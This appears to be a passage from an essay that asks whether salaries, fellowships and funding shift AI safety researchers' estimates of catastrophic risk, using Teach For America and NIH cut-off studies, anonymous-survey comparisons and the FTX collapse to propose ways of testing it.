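The best data on beliefs come from Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in poor American schools for two years. In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others*, Mo and Conn (2017) used a survey of over 32,000 applicants to study whether people join such programmes because they already share the outlook of disadvantaged Americans, or acquire that outlook by serving. They found that serving moves participants' beliefs towards those of disadvantaged people.

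Conn, Lovison and Mo (2020) used the same design to study views on schools in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education*. Neither applicants nor staff knew the cut-off score. Applicants just above it were 30 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below, so a three-point jump in average belief at the cut-off implies that taking part changed beliefs by ten points. On a 100-point scale of agreement, participants averaged 25 and similar non-participants 35 for the statement that poor families value education less than richer ones. Support for expanding charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, averaged 54 among participants and 66 among non-participants. Views on teachers' unions and performance pay did not differ.

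Selection alone can't explain these differences. Career incentives don't explain them well either, because former participants have founded several charter networks, so ambition should have made people more favourable to charter schools, if anything. Two years in a classroom seems a more likely cause. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) also found that taking part made people more optimistic about poor children's prospects and more likely to work in education. If a safety fellowship produced a similar jump in p(doom), it would show that joining changes beliefs, but not that money was the reason. To isolate the effect of money, the programme could pay a randomly chosen half of its fellows more.

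Only 21% of the applicants whom Conn and colleagues contacted finished the survey, which could distort the results if different kinds of people replied on each side of the cut-off. Conn and colleagues also tried to show that teaching, rather than admission alone, had changed people's views. They found smaller effects for admission, but this was almost certain, because the admission estimate divides the same jump in belief by the jump in offers, which is larger than the jump in teaching. They then compared admitted applicants who taught with those who didn't, and views differed on 15 of 19 questions. But people who turn down a place may have thought differently from the start, which is the selection problem that the cut-off was meant to solve.

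*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) applies the design to scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A test found no significant excess of scores just above the cutoff, which would be expected if anybody could nudge favoured applicants over it. Scientists who narrowly missed were more likely to drop out, but those who carried on later published more highly cited work than the narrow winners. Dropout could explain some of that difference if the weaker scientists gave up. Dropout could also bias a study of p(doom). If rejected applicants who are less worried give up on AI safety, the remaining ones will look as worried as the fellows, even if the fellowship raised estimates, so researchers would need to survey everyone who applied.

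MATS would suit such a study because it rejects most applicants and, by its own count, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. But its mentors make their own ranked lists, so there is no single cut-off. The samples would also be small. With 60 people on each side and risk estimates as spread out as those at the 2026 Summit, the difference in averages would have a standard error of 4.4 points. If winning a place raised the chance of entering the field by 50 percentage points, the standard error for the effect of entering it would double to 8.8. Recording people's estimates before admissions results came out and comparing how much each person's estimate changed could reduce that to about four.

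### After leaving

Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His sacrifice is good evidence that he isn't exaggerating the danger to profit from Anthropic shares. His OpenAI shares are also an unlikely motive, since attacking all the leading companies would be an odd way to raise the value of those shares. He could still want attention or the approval of worried friends. The sacrifice also doesn't show when he became worried, so selection, persuasion or both could explain his views.

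If employment at Anthropic strongly distorted what people say about the risk, Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, would have been less likely to agree about it. But both men chose to speak, and colleagues who disagreed with them may have kept quiet. David Dalrymple's case is harder to explain by incentives, since he cut his estimate sharply while still running a safety programme.

Changes in people's risk estimates after they leave a safety job are hard to interpret because people often leave after changing their minds. Suppose a researcher at a safety charity publicly puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30%, privately drops to 10%, resigns and then announces the lower figure. It will look as if losing the salary changed the estimate, even though the estimate changed before the resignation. The next employer may also reward a different answer. A useful comparison needs a private estimate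 from before the person decided to leave, and another from after they have settled into work where nobody cares about their estimate.

### Anonymous and public statements

If people knowingly exaggerate for their careers, they should give lower estimates when nobody can identify them. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey allows a rough check because respondents could choose whether to name their employer. The 27 who named one gave a mean estimate of about 38% on the second question, compared with 45% for the 17 who didn't. Exaggeration would have produced the opposite pattern, which suggests that people may have felt pressure to sound less alarmed.

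The difference could, however, reflect where the 17 people who withheld their employer worked, because MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than the rest. If five of the 17 worked at MIRI and everyone answered like their colleagues who gave their employer, the 17 would average 43%, almost the observed figure. A better test would randomly assign half of a group to answer under their names and half to answer anonymously. With 100 people in each half and the Summit's spread of estimates, the difference would have a standard error of 3.4 points, so the test could detect a gap of seven points or more.

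People may also give different figures in public without being insincere. Axios notes that at an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. A researcher who knows this might give a newspaper a more cautious number. This test can also only detect deliberate exaggeration, because if a salary has changed what someone sincerely believes, their anonymous and public answers will match.

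Anonymity doesn't remove the incentives of the people who write the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement, and that some researchers thought this might have influenced how its survey framed existential risk. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should ask AI researchers whether they share the concern. Critics could test their suspicion by writing their own version of the questions and giving it to a random half of the next sample.

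### When funding changes

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was close to a natural experiment, because it cut off funding for reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. If incentives drive belief, people who depended on that money should have lowered their estimates of AI risk. But ChatGPT came out the same month, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effect of losing funding from the effect of ChatGPT's release.

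Comparing people who had FTX grants with similar people who had other funders would avoid this problem. If the first group's mean fell by two points while the other's rose by three, the lost funding would account for the five-point difference, assuming ChatGPT affected both groups equally. Nobody appears to have collected these estimates, and asking people now what they believed in 2022 would give unreliable answers.

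Funding also changes who belongs to the field. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalls nearly leaving effective altruism about six months before FTX collapsed, because the flood of money seemed to be lowering the community's standards. Some people may therefore leave during a boom while others join for the pay, and the field's average risk estimate can move in either direction without anyone changing their own.

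The wealth that Anthropic's staff may now give away is a weaker test of whether funding affects risk estimates than FTX's collapse. Better AI models raise the value of the company's shares, which could increase the money available for safety work. They also give people new reasons to worry, so funding and risk estimates could rise together even if neither affected the other.
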